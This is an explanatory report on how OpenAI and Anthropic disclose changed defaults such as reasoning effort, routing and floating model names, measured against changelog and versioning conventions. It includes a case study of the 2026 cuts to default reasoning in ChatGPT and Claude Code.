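# Documenting changed defaults in AI products: what companies can be expected to disclose, and what changelogs reveal about intent

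## What is a default in an AI product, and when is a change to it silent?

A default is the value a product uses when the user hasn't chosen one. In an AI product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, defaults determine which model answers a question, how long the model reasons first, what standing instructions it follows and what happens to the conversation afterwards. The company can change nearly all of these on its own computers at any time.

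On January 10, 2026, OpenAI cut the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at two ChatGPT settings, Standard and Light. Standard was the default, so a subscriber who asked the same question on January 9 and January 11 without changing any settings could expect less reasoning the second time. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the change in an entry dated February 4, 25 days after the change. OpenAI said it made the change because it had seen users prefer faster responses.

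A change is silent if the provider does not tell affected users about it when it takes effect. If the first public record comes afterwards, as it did here, that record is a late disclosure. How much that matters depends on what changed and whether the user could have seen or reversed it.

### The layers of an AI product

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort changes to a running AI system into three groups: changes to the model itself; changes to the system around it, such as its instructions, filters and routing; and differences between surfaces, such as a company's chatbot and its API, the interface through which developers' programs call the same models. They observe that governance rules mostly address the model, while many changes happen in the system around it. A finer division helps the person using the product.

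The model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and in a hosted product only the provider can replace them. A ChatGPT user sees a model name, but the model's behavior can change while the name stays the same. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant under its existing name to make its answers easier to read and less heavy on bullet points. Outsiders cannot tell whether a change like that comes from new weights or from another part of the product. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers on their disclosure practices, and none of the seven that also run a chatbot disclosed which dated version of a model the chatbot was using. Users, mostly paying ones, can go back to an older model for a while. OpenAI gave paid users 90 days' notice before retiring o3 from ChatGPT and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5.

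The system prompt is the set of instructions the provider gives the model before the user's first message. Users can sometimes read a prompt similar to the one used in their chat. Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives one version of the core prompt for each current Claude model. That version applies in some chats with web search turned off, while other chats use versions that Anthropic does not publish. Users cannot delete a system prompt, but a product may offer settings that counteract it. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a more conversational default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant in an entry it labeled a system prompt update, and pointed users to a menu where they could pick a different base style and tone.

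Reasoning effort, which ChatGPT calls thinking time, is a setting for how much a model thinks before and while it answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains how the company sets it in Claude Code, its programming tool. More thinking generally gives better output but takes longer and uses up more of the customer's allowance. Anthropic chooses a default level that balances these effects, and the product sends it to the model with each request unless the user has selected another. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Claude Code users could change the effort level by hand, while subscribers on the Pro versions of Claude's desktop app and of Cowork, another Anthropic product, could not, so the default was the only setting they had.

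Routing decides which of several models gets a message. GPT-5 arrived in ChatGPT in August 2025 as a group of models behind a router that switches to deeper reasoning when needed (Fortune, 2025). Paid users of a later model, GPT-5.5, could turn automatic switching between its fast and reasoning versions on or off, according to OpenAI. Some routing is harder to see. In July 2026 OpenAI replaced the model that users get after reaching their usage limit, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* say the replacement is not in the model menu because it serves only as a fallback.

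Memory covers what a product carries forward between conversations or within a long one. Users control some of it directly. OpenAI's Computer History feature lets ChatGPT refer to a person's recent activity in Mac apps and websites. It shipped off by default, with controls to pause it and to inspect or delete what it has collected. Developers control other memory defaults. Long sessions need compaction, in which software condenses earlier material to make room. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI made compaction run in the background by default in its interface for building agents. OpenAI's *Changelog* warns that this may increase usage and names the parameter that restores the old behavior. Developers can act on this information, but people using their apps probably never hear of the change.

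The same split between developers and their customers applies to the display of reasoning. With Claude Opus 5.5, the short notes that the model writes between steps of a task moved into a part of the response that is empty by default. An application that showed those notes as progress updates therefore "goes quiet", in the words of Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, and returns no error. The developer can restore the text with one setting, but the application's users see only that the updates have stopped, unless the developer explains why.

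Undoing a default is least effective at the data-use layer, because the change applies only from then on. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), from The AI Downside, a website critical of the industry, summarizes OpenAI's documentation as saying that the company trains on consumer conversations unless the user turns a setting off, and excludes business and API data unless the customer opts in. Opting out does not affect data that OpenAI has already used. The site also relays web forum complaints that the setting had turned itself back on. OpenAI says it respects opt-outs, and the forum posts alone are not enough to establish whether the setting malfunctioned or the users misremembered it.

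### How a change reaches users

All of these can be server-side changes, which the provider makes on its own computers and which leave the user nothing to install. Developers who build on ordinary software components get numbered versions, so they can test a new one and decide when to adopt it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) argues that hosted language models break this arrangement because their behavior can change with no change of version or address. A server-side change can still be announced. In June 2026 OpenAI replaced the speech-to-text model behind ChatGPT's dictation, called the change "a behind-the-scenes update" and published an entry explaining what had improved.

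Providers rarely switch everyone at once. In a gradual rollout, they extend a change to more accounts over days or weeks, so it has no single effective date. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe a redesign that some eligible Pro subscribers would see by default, which they could turn off, and say that a small group of subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan would also see it. An entry published on the first day of a rollout comes before the change for most readers, while one published on the last day comes after it.

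A/B tests, in which a provider gives different users different versions and compares the results, further complicate the record of changes. OpenAI attributes its periodic adjustments of default thinking time to "ongoing experiments" on the balance between quality and speed, but does not describe their design. If those experiments assign different thinking times to different users, two people on the same plan can have different defaults at the same time, and neither can tell from using the product whether they are in a test, in a rollout or imagining a difference. A provider may also reasonably hesitate to log a change that it could withdraw within a week.

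### Pinned versions and floating names

Developers who call a model from their own programs can request a pinned version, a name that is meant to always return the same model. Chatbot users lack this protection. Developers can also use a floating name, which the provider may point to a newer model. OpenAI's "chat-latest" is a floating name for whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI updated it in June, August and October 2026 while recommending other models for commercial use. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases, by Abraham and Bucknall's count.

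Nobody can reliably tell a floating model name from a pinned one by looking at it. The name "claude-sonnet-4-5" floats and "claude-sonnet-4-6" is pinned, though neither contains a date. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that undated names in the newer format point to the latest model. A public table showing which version each floating name currently points to would clear this up, but only two of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined publish one.

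Pinning a model name also leaves parts of the system free to change. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing name, but it reserves the right to change the systems around the model, including the router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and the logic that selects each piece of output text. It says these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behavior, and tells developers who notice unexpected behavior under an unchanged name to suspect the updates first. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) adds that a provider may modify the model itself behind a pinned endpoint, for example to block a new way around its safety rules. Outside researchers have developed ways to measure such changes.

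The hosting company Replicate offers a stronger guarantee. It labels each deployed model with a hash, a fingerprint computed from the model's contents, so a customer who noted the hash last year can confirm that today's model is identical, bit for bit. Abraham and Bucknall found no other company in their sample that offered this.

### Why defaults matter

Research on choice suggests that many users do not routinely adjust their settings, which makes a changed default more than a small inconvenience. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets from 55 studies with 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared people who had to act to get an option with people who got it unless they acted. Making the option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets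 with a yes-or-no choice, the average increase was about 27 percentage points.

The results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default backfired. Jachimowicz and colleagues estimated that about 98 percent of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling noise. Defaults worked better in consumer decisions than elsewhere, and when people could read them as a recommendation or as the status quo. The effort of switching away made no detectable difference, but few of the studies had varied it much, so this is weak evidence that effort does not matter.

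None of this research concerned AI products, since the search for studies ended in 2017. Its yes-or-no design applies closely to a training opt-out and more loosely to a graded setting like reasoning effort. It doesn't apply where users have no control, because they can't choose whether to keep the default. Usage figures from ChatGPT are consistent with the meta-analysis. The Decoder reported that after GPT-5 introduced automatic routing, the share of free users who used reasoning models rose from under 1 percent to 7 percent, and the share of Plus subscribers rose from 7 to 24 percent. The models changed at the same time, so the default doesn't explain the whole increase. Most users of Anthropic's Claude Code kept a lowered effort setting even after the company added reminders that they could raise it.

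The participants in these experiments could at least see the option they were given, but someone who does not know that a default has changed has no reason to consider rejecting it.

### Five degrees of disclosure

Providers tell users about changed defaults in ways that differ in both timing and reach. From the most to the least forthcoming:

1. Notice in the product. The provider tells people where they are already working. Anthropic explained its March 2026 reduction of Claude Code's default effort in a dialog inside the program.
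2. An entry at the time. The provider publishes a dated item in a changelog, which is a cumulative list of changes, or in release notes, which describe an update for users. OpenAI's *Changelog* has one for May 29, 2026, when the company began by default to keep cached prompts for 24 hours, where it had previously held them only in working memory. Customers with a zero-retention arrangement were exempt.
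3. Late disclosure. The first public record follows the change, as with ChatGPT's thinking time in January 2026.
4. Admission only when asked. The provider confirms the change to those who raise it. In September 2025 ChatGPT began switching models in the middle of emotionally sensitive conversations, and Nick Turley, who ran the product, wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that it would say which model was active "when asked".
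5. None. The provider never records the change, and outsiders discover it by measurement or not at all.

One change can fall under two of these degrees. Turley's statement described the new routing publicly, after what he called strong reactions from users, and he noted that OpenAI had mentioned the idea before. Only the switches on individual messages stayed hidden until someone asked. A company also cannot announce a change that it does not know it has made. When OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's thinking time in January, it also lowered a third setting, Extended. OpenAI says this was unintentional, and it restored the setting on February 4.

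Press coverage tends to call a changed default "quiet" or "silent" both when the company didn't record the change and when it did but the change went unnoticed. An example of the second kind is OpenAI's decision in December 2025 to stop routing harder questions to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan. OpenAI recorded the change in a release notes entry dated December 11, which WIRED later spotted. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* ran under the line "They're betting people won't notice", and The Decoder wrote that OpenAI had "quietly removed" the feature.

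A fair test is whether a user who read all of the provider's public pages on the day of a change would have known about it. That user would have known about the routing in December but could not have known about the thinking time in January. Abraham and Bucknall instead count an update as silent when no disclosure ties it to a named version and an effective date, regardless of when the disclosure appeared. By that standard the January change stopped being silent on February 4, but this did little for users who had spent January wondering why the answers had become thinner. A release note published at the time of the change would have addressed their complaint. The December change already had one, but few people on a free plan read release notes, so the remedy there would have been a message in ChatGPT itself.

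## What do release-note norms ask for, and do AI companies meet them?

Software developers have written conventions for recording changes, and these already cover most of what an AI company would need to say about a changed default. The conventions are voluntary, but users can hold a project to one it says it follows. They were developed for software that people install in numbered versions, so they only partly apply to a hosted chatbot.

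### What the conventions require

Keep a Changelog, a guide first published in 2014, reached version 2.0.0 in June 2026. By its own account, tens of thousands of open-source projects have adopted its format. Developers date each version and list its notable changes under six headings: Added, Changed, Deprecated, Removed, Fixed and Security. A change that will break somebody's program gets a bold marker, and the entry must make clear what breaks.

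For defaults, the useful distinction is between Changed and Fixed. An entry goes under Fixed if the old behavior was a bug, and under Changed if it was intended. For ChatGPT's thinking time, the intended cut to Standard and Light is a Changed entry, and the restoration of Extended is a Fixed one. A company that sorts its entries this way also discloses whether its actions were intentional.

The guide lets developers amend a changelog when they forgot to record a change or later discovered that it broke something, ideally with the date of the amendment. OpenAI's late entry on thinking time meets that standard because it gives the dates of both the change and the entry. But the guide treats amendment as a remedy for forgetting and does not address a company that knew about a change and waited to record it.

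Under the guide, developers keep a complete changelog and write their release notes from it, often in "a marketing voice". A changelog with gaps can mislead as much as no changelog, because readers assume it is complete. Projects without version numbers are still expected to keep one, and those that release continuously, such as ChatGPT, can use dated entries instead.

Semantic Versioning, a specification that GitHub cofounder Tom Preston-Werner originally wrote, uses the version number to warn of incompatible changes. In a number like 2.4.1, the developer raises the first part for incompatible changes, the second for compatible new features and the third for compatible bug fixes. Anyone whose program depends on the software can then accept updates that don't change the first part.

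Whether a changed default counts as incompatible depends on what the developer has promised. The specification doesn't mention defaults, but it requires every project to declare a public API, in the code or in documentation, and the numbering rules apply to that declaration. If the documentation states that a setting defaults to "high", a switch to "medium" alters the declared behavior, and a strict reader would expect the first number to go up. If the documentation never gave the value, the developer can change it in a minor update without breaking the rules. This rewards vagueness, which makes the rule awkward to apply to AI products, whose makers have left much of what users depend on undeclared.

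Another of the specification's rules applies more directly to AI products. Once a developer releases a version, its contents must not change, and any modification needs a new version number. Even a developer who has made an incompatible change by mistake must fix it in a new release and, where appropriate, tell users about the faulty version. Pinned model versions are the AI industry's nearest equivalent, but ChatGPT's model names don't guarantee that the underlying model stays the same.

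Both texts call for a warning before a feature is removed. Semantic Versioning says at least one minor release should include the deprecation notice before a major release removes the feature, and Keep a Changelog adds that the notice should name the version that will remove it. Neither sets a notice period in days, but AI companies do, because their customers cannot simply stay on an old version. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, fifteen days later, whereas users of o3 later got 90 days. A changed default removes nothing, so the deprecation rules don't strictly apply, although advance notice would be just as useful.

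The closest rule to the ChatGPT case comes from scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library. *Unboxing Default Argument Breaking Changes in 1 + 2 Data Science Libraries* (Montandon, Silva and colleagues, 2024) explains that when scikit-learn's maintainers change a parameter's default value, they have to give the old value, the new value and the version in which the change took effect. The library's release notes also have a section headed "Changed models". In *Version 0.21.3* (2019), for example, this section covers components that may behave differently with the same data and parameters. Later release notes attribute such differences mostly to bug fixes, improvements in the modelling logic and changes in random sampling. Under a similar convention, ChatGPT subscribers would have had a place to check for changed defaults in January.

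Apple's requirement for apps is looser. Rule 2.3.12 of its App Review Guidelines, as quoted in Small Technology Foundation's *Write What's New text for iOS App Store*, requires developers to describe new features and product changes clearly in an update's "What's New" text. They may describe simple bug fixes, security updates and performance improvements generically, but must list more significant changes. A lower reasoning default is hard to classify as a simple bug fix, so the rule would seem to require a mention if the change arrived in an app update. Apple's reviewers could enforce this only if they knew about the change.

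### How well developers follow them

Version numbers are fairly reliable, at least in Java. Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking Bad?*, examined 119,879 upgrades of libraries in Maven Central, a public repository of Java software, and 293,817 programs that used them. Their tool compares the compiled code of two versions of a library, lists the changes that could stop an existing program from connecting to it, and finds the places in real programs that those changes would break. They found that 83.4 percent of upgrades complied with Semantic Versioning. Among the releases whose numbers indicated compatibility, 20.1 percent contained a breaking change. That share fell from 67.7 percent in 2005 to 16.0 percent in 2018, and the breaks affected only 7.9 percent of the programs.

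A changed default would not appear in these figures, because the old program still connects and runs. Developers call this a behavioral breaking change, meaning that the software behaves differently although its interface stays the same. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) gives a new default setting as an example and describes a confusing failure in a chatbot plugin for coffee-shop polls. The plugin asked lodash, a JavaScript library, for three random items, but after an upgrade the same request returned only one. The request caused no error, but the plugin stored an empty list of venues and failed six tests, and the error messages pointed to the test file instead of lodash.

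*Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi et al., 2026) reviews 97 studies and compares 43 ways of detecting breaking changes. The methods are accurate when a developer has removed or renamed something, but they catch few changes in behavior. A change in a library's behavior triggers no warning when a program that uses it is built or loaded, and most projects lack the tests that would reveal it. The review also found that popular functions break about as often as obscure ones, possibly because maintainers can't easily tell which functions people rely on. An AI company has less of an excuse, because it runs the servers and can count how many requests depend on a default before changing it.

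Montandon and colleagues searched the source code of three Python libraries for the maintainers' notices of changes and found 93 changed default values: 77 in scikit-learn, 11 in pandas and 5 in NumPy. They then looked for public programs that relied on those values. For scikit-learn, they examined 194,099 notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results, and found that 35 percent were exposed to at least one changed default. The figure was 21 percent for pandas and about 0.1 percent for NumPy. Three-quarters of the scikit-learn changes altered a function's behavior, and most of the maintainers' reasons concerned making the library easier to maintain.

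An example from Montandon and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. They trained a scikit-learn classifier to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics, leaving every setting except the random seed at its default. The same code sorted 5 percent of the test posts correctly with version 0.21 of the library and 82 percent with version 0.22, in which the maintainers had changed the formula behind one default. Montandon and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the problem, so it is weak evidence about the typical change, and the new default was far better than the old one. The change would still have baffled anyone trying to reproduce an earlier result. Earlier research they cite found that fewer than 14 percent of public notebooks record which library versions they need. People who wrote the other notebooks are in much the same position as a developer who calls a floating model name.

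The count of 93 excludes any default that changed without a notice, because Montandon and colleagues worked from the maintainers' own notices. Their study shows how many programs a documented change can reach, but not how many changes went undocumented.

The evidence on omissions comes from complaints. In *Demystifying Software Release Note Issues on GitHub*, Wu, He and colleagues (2022) collected 1,731 issues (reports filed against a project) that had "release note" in the title and were active in the first half of 2021. Two of the researchers read them all and kept the 909 that described an actual problem. Of the 251 problems with the content of notes, 157 were about completeness and 94 were about errors. Breaking changes were the item most often missing, with 31 cases. Another 93 complaints were about releases that had no notes at all, and some users said that notes had arrived too late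 to help. These complaints show which gaps bother people enough to report, but not what share of releases have gaps.

Release notes give reasons for changes even less often. *Establishing Traceability between Release Notes & Software Artifacts* (Nath, Roy and Jahan, 2025) sorted release notes from ten popular GitHub projects by whether they explained what had changed, why, and how the developers had done it. It found that 55 percent explained only what had changed, 13 percent explained what and how, 21 percent explained what and why, and 11 percent covered all three, so about two in three gave no reason for the change.

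Release notes also vary with the kind of software. *SmartNote* (2025) summarizes a 2023 analysis of 612 release notes from 233 projects, which found that system software and libraries were more likely to record breaking changes, while software tools emphasized enhancements. AI companies' developer interfaces resemble libraries and their chatbots resemble tools, so the companies may well be more candid in their developer documentation about what might go wrong.

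The projects in these studies are mostly open source, and few have a commercial reason to hide a breaking change, yet they still leave such changes out. So when an AI company fails to record a changed default, neglect could explain it, and the omission alone is weak evidence that the company chose to conceal the change.

### Why "bug fixes and performance improvements" became common

Apple's rule permits a generic line for minor updates, and writing a more specific note takes time. Developers in a survey that Wu and colleagues cite said that a release note could take up to eight hours to write by hand. One developer in Wu and colleagues' own sample called it "a very boring task". Some maintainers argued that their changes were too minor or too internal to be worth a note, while others agreed that notes were necessary but said they had no time to write them. Frequent releases make this worse,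 because a team that ships an update every week has to write more notes, with less to report in most of them.

A generic line can also be accurate on the day of the update and misleading later. An app update may contain code for a feature that the company switches on from its servers weeks afterwards, and only for some users. The developers have nothing to announce when they submit the update, and switching the feature on doesn't create a new version to attach a note to.

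Apple's rules now have the side effect of preventing developers who change something on the server from adding a note about it under the version people already have. MacRumors (2018) reported that from April of that year developers could edit the "What's New" text only when submitting a new version, which put every change to the text through Apple's review. The outlet guessed that Apple wanted more control over what appeared in its store.

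The company's own website is therefore the natural place to record server-side changes. No outside reviewer checks what the company posts there, and users get no update prompt to remind them to look. In 115 of the complaints that Wu and colleagues gathered, people struggled to find release notes or wanted them in more places, even for software that announces each new version.

### How OpenAI's and Anthropic's records compare

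OpenAI and Anthropic both keep several dated records of changes. OpenAI publishes release notes for ChatGPT, for its models, and for its business and university customers, as well as a changelog for developers. Anthropic publishes a version-by-version changelog for Claude Code, a weekly digest of highlights, and pages on what is different in new Claude models. Someone affected by a changed default would want to know when it changed, for whom, from what to what, why, and how to undo it. Eight entries from 2026 compare as follows.

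| Change | Date | Affected users | Old and new value | Reason | Way to revert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: thinking time in ChatGPT | Changed January 10, recorded February 4 | Users of GPT-5.2 Thinking at Standard or Light | "Lowered", no amounts | Users preferred faster responses | Choose another level |
| OpenAI: composer predictions in Codex | October 9 | Personal Pro subscribers aged 18 or over | New feature, on | None | Named setting |
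| OpenAI: default presets in ChatGPT Work | October 26, gradual | "Some" Plus and Pro subscribers | GPT-6.1 Sol at Light; now GPT-6.1 Terra at Medium | None | None given |
| OpenAI: access to ChatGPT in Microsoft Word | Announced September 17 for October 1 | Enterprise and Edu customers | New value only: on | None | Switch for administrators |
| Anthropic: trusted certificates in Claude Code | April 10 | Not specified | New value; old one implied | Company networks work without extra setup | Named variable |
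| Anthropic: session recaps in Claude Code | April 15 | Users who had turned off usage reporting | New value: on | None | Menu or named variable |
| Anthropic: auto mode in Claude Code | Announced August 3–7 for August 14 | New sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans | New value only | None | None in the digest |
| Anthropic: reasoning effort in Claude Opus 5.5 | When a developer adopts the model | API requests that set no effort level | High; now medium | None | Set the level explicitly |

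Eight entries are too few to estimate how often either company meets these norms, and they don't cover changes that were never recorded. In this sample, both companies date their changes and usually say who will notice, but only two entries give a reason. Nath and colleagues found the same weakness in open source. One of the two is OpenAI's late entry on the thinking-time cut, which is better explained than most of the entries that appeared on time.

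The October 9 entry on composer predictions is a nearly exemplary release note. The feature suggests the user's next message in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI listed who would get it and with which models, said it was on by default, named the switch that turns it off, and added that generating predictions would not use up the subscriber's allowance during the beta. It did not explain why the feature should be on for people who hadn't asked for it. Companies are usually glad to announce new features, though, so this entry is an easier test of disclosure than a change to something people already use.

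In one such change, on October 26, OpenAI altered some default presets in ChatGPT Work, each of which pairs a model with a level of effort. The entry gives both the old and new pairings, which few entries do. It doesn't specify which users are affected, only that some Plus and Pro subscribers "may see" the new pairing. Subscribers who read the note can check the menu to see whether they have it.

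OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* carried an entry on the same model that day, which said that these customers' default presets would not change. Business customers also get better notice in other ways. They had two weeks' warning that access to ChatGPT in Word would be on by default. When OpenAI decided to retire custom GPTs, the tailored versions of ChatGPT that customers had built, it published a schedule on September 11 with separate dates for the start of migration, the end of new creation and the final retirement. Creation was due to end on October 26, and an entry that day confirmed that it had ended for the affected customers. OpenAI also introduced several new permissions switched off, so that an administrator could decide whether to enable them. An organization with hundreds of accounts has somebody whose job includes reading these notes, which probably explains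 part of the difference.

A company can inform the affected users of a change and still leave important details out of its public notes. On September 29, OpenAI wrote in its notes that usage allowances on the $200 Pro plan were "changing" and that affected users would receive an email with details. On October 29, it wrote that it had canceled the "reduction" announced in that email. Anyone relying on the public notes learned that OpenAI had planned to reduce the allowances only after it had dropped the plan. A usage allowance isn't a default, but a company could handle a changed default the same way.

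Old and new values can be hard to state because users see a label, and the company changes what the label refers to. In January, OpenAI reduced the thinking time for ChatGPT's Standard setting but kept the setting's name. It published no figures for that reduction or for a further "small" one on February 3. In its October note on GPT-6 Pro, OpenAI promised "faster responses" without explaining what made them faster, so a reader cannot tell whether the model now thinks less or OpenAI runs it more efficiently.

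When Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium for Opus 5.5, it disclosed both labels but warned that the new model tends to think more at a given level than its predecessor. Developers therefore have to run tests, as Anthropic recommends, to learn what the change means in practice. The change differs from the ChatGPT one mainly in its delivery. OpenAI made its reduction under a model name that subscribers were already using, while Anthropic introduced the lower default with a new model name. Developers who kept calling Opus 5 kept the old default, and those who switched could read about the difference first, which is close to what Semantic Versioning requires.

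Anthropic's Claude Code changelog is the most detailed of these records. The company generates the page from a file in the project's GitHub repository, and a user can check the installed version with one command. The entries are often exact. For example, one from April 2026 records that a limit rose from 250 to 1,536 characters. Because earlier entries stay on the page, one entry can fill a gap in another. The April 15 entry on session recaps doesn't give the old value, but an entry from the day before shows that users who had turned off usage reporting previously had to force the feature on.

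All this detail makes the important items hard to spot. The change to recaps, for example, is the thirteenth of 33 items for its version. Some of the complaints that Wu and colleagues collected were about important changes getting lost in a poor layout. Anthropic's weekly digest is meant to help by selecting the features most likely to affect people's work. At least seven of the 24 digests from late March to September 11, 2026 announced a new default of some kind, which gives an idea of how often defaults change in a product like this.

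The selection is not always what a cautious user would choose. In auto mode, a classifier decides which of Claude's actions to allow or block, replacing the usual permission requests, so making it the default changes how actions on the user's computer are approved. Anthropic gave about a week's notice, which is more than most changed defaults get. But the digest led with a feature that lets Claude Code sessions message one another. It listed auto mode second among three other items and didn't explain there how to return to the previous mode.

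Users also cannot judge from Claude Code's version numbers whether an update is safe to accept. Over the same months, the numbers rose from 2.1.83 to 2.1.269. Under Semantic Versioning, a release that raises only the last part of the number should contain only compatible bug fixes, but these releases brought new features, new default models and the new permission mode. Anthropic does not state on the changelog page that it follows the specification, so it has not broken a promise.

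The changelog, though longer than the digest, also omitted the biggest change of the week of April 13–17. According to that week's digest, Claude Opus 4.7 became the default model on the Max and Team Premium plans. The changelog entries for that week's versions, as they stood on April 18, mention a new effort level for Opus 4.7 and several related fixes, but not that it had become the default. This is probably because the changelog describes the program, while the default model depends on the customer's plan.

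OpenAI's model notes have a similar gap. On June 6, 2025, the company wrote that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini because its monitoring had detected more content flags. It had deployed that version less than a week earlier, but the notes have no entry for the deployment. Keep a Changelog tells developers to list a withdrawn version and mark it as withdrawn.

Publishing the changed text avoids some of these problems. Anyone who keeps copies of Anthropic's published system prompts can see which sentences have changed. OpenAI's January entry on the personality of GPT-5.2 Instant described the intended effect but not the wording. The description is easier to read, but nobody outside the company can check it against the instructions.

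Even an accurate changelog can mislead readers about intent. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic recorded that a keyboard shortcut in Claude Code now cleared everything the user had typed, instead of deleting only back to the start of the line. A day later it restored the earlier behavior and listed this as "Fixed". Someone who read only that entry would have assumed that Anthropic was repairing an accident rather than reversing a decision. By Keep a Changelog's test, the entry belongs under "Changed", because the behavior it undid had been deliberate. Anthropic handled another reversal that week more clearly. When it removed a cap on certain retries a day after adding it, it called this a reversion and explained that the cap had traded long waits for more outright failures.

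## What happened when Claude Code and ChatGPT lowered their default reasoning?

In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each decided that one of its products reasoned for longer than most users wanted, and lowered the default. OpenAI did this in ChatGPT on January 10, explained the change in a short release note dated February 4, and kept the lower default. Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code on March 4 and announced the change that day, but reversed it within weeks and published a postmortem explaining what went wrong and why.

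### Claude Code from February to April

Anthropic brought Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February with the effort level set to high. Some users found that the model occasionally thought so long that the program seemed frozen. In its April 23 postmortem, Anthropic says that medium effort showed "slightly lower intelligence" in its own tests but cut the wait considerably on most tasks. Medium also made subscribers' usage allowances last longer, so Anthropic made it the default.

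Complaints about quality followed. The postmortem traces them to three changes, the first of which was the lower default. The table shows which of them Anthropic also recorded in Claude Code's changelog.

| Date (2026) | Event | Changelog entry at the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Default effort goes from high to medium | Yes, for Opus 4.6 on the Max and Team plans |
| March 26 | Claude Code starts clearing old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug | No |
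| April 2 | A user publishes an analysis of session logs | |
| April 6 | Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replies | |
| April 7 | High effort returns for business customers and some others | Yes |
| April 10 | Anthropic fixes the bug | No |
| April 16 | A new system prompt line limits the length of Claude's messages | No |
| April 20 | Anthropic removes that line | Unclear |
| April 22 | High effort returns for Pro and Max subscribers | Yes |
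| April 23 | Anthropic publishes the postmortem and resets all subscribers' usage limits | |

### What Anthropic told users in March

Anthropic disclosed the lower default in the Claude Code changelog under version 2.1.68, dated March 4. It wrote that Opus 4.6 now used medium effort for Max and Team subscribers, called medium "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" and named the command for changing it. A company can edit a changelog later, but NewReleases, a release-tracking service, copied these notes within hours, and its copy, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, contains the same line.

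Anthropic also says it explained the change in a dialog inside the program. Cherny, writing as bcherny on the forum Hacker News in April, added that the dialog let users opt out and that Claude Code displayed the effort level the first few times they opened it. The changelog supports the second point, since version 2.1.69, released on March 5, added the effort level to the logo and the progress indicator. Neither account reproduces the dialog's wording, so it's unclear whether it told users that medium had scored slightly lower in Anthropic's tests. The changelog line omits both that result and the old value.

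The March 4 line's biggest fault is that it names too few of the affected users. According to the postmortem, the change affected Sonnet 4.6 as well as Opus 4.6. When Anthropic raised the default again in April, its release notes listed everyone moving up from medium, including Pro and Enterprise customers, users who paid for Claude Code with an API key, and users who reached Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The March 4 line mentions none of these groups, and no changelog entry between then and April 7 records a lower default for them.

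A Pro subscriber who read every release note in March would therefore have concluded that the default had changed only for other users. If that subscriber saw the dialog, the omission did little harm. Otherwise, only Max users were told about the change, although both groups used the same program.

The notice didn't reach everyone, even in the groups it named. One user who replied to Cherny on Hacker News had not known about the medium default "until the quality of output nosedived", and estimated losing perhaps a day of work. This is a single anecdote, and the user may have clicked through the dialog without reading it, but a changelog entry cannot prevent this sort of failure.

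Anthropic then tried to make the setting more visible. According to the postmortem, it added notices at startup and an effort selector, and brought back "ultrathink", a keyword users could type to get high effort for one turn. Most users stayed on medium anyway. People tend to keep defaults whether or not they suit them, and some users may have missed the notices, so staying on medium may not have meant that it suited them. Anthropic does not report how many users saw a notice and decided to stay.

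The changelog shows a less orderly series of changes. The postmortem presents ultrathink's return as a response to complaints that arrived after the rollout, but the changelog lists it alongside the new default in version 2.1.68. Cherny dated the new default to March 3, so the rollout may have started a day before the notes came out, or the postmortem may have the order wrong. On March 10, Anthropic replaced a persistent effort icon with a brief notification, which made the setting easier to miss in at least one place. The same release removed max, the top effort level. By April 6 Cherny was recommending max to people who wanted more thinking, but no changelog entry records its return.

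### What users found, and how Anthropic replied

On April 2, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, filed a report on Claude Code's public GitHub page whose title called the program "unusable for complex engineering tasks" since its February updates. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Laurenzo analyzed 234,760 tool calls (actions by the model, such as reading a file or running a command) from 6,852 sessions. Laurenzo found that the depth of Claude's thinking had fallen by about 67 percent by late February. The report drew more than 2,200 reactions.

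The report reached Hacker News on April 6. Cherny replied in the thread (Hacker News, *Issue*) about four hours later, with a text he had also posted on GitHub. He thanked Laurenzo for the analysis but disputed part of it. Claude Code had begun using a setting that hid the model's thinking from the screen and left it out of the transcripts stored on a user's computer, so someone analyzing those transcripts could mistake hidden thinking for missing thinking. Cherny said the setting did not affect how much Claude thought.

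This is a serious objection to the 67 percent figure, but it doesn't refute the complaint. Transcripts include tool calls even when the thinking is hidden, so hiding it affects evidence about what Claude did less than evidence about how long it thought. Cherny also accepted that two real changes would have affected thinking depth. The first came on February 9, when Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 and made "adaptive thinking" the default, which lets the model decide how long to think instead of working to a fixed budget. The second was the change to medium effort.

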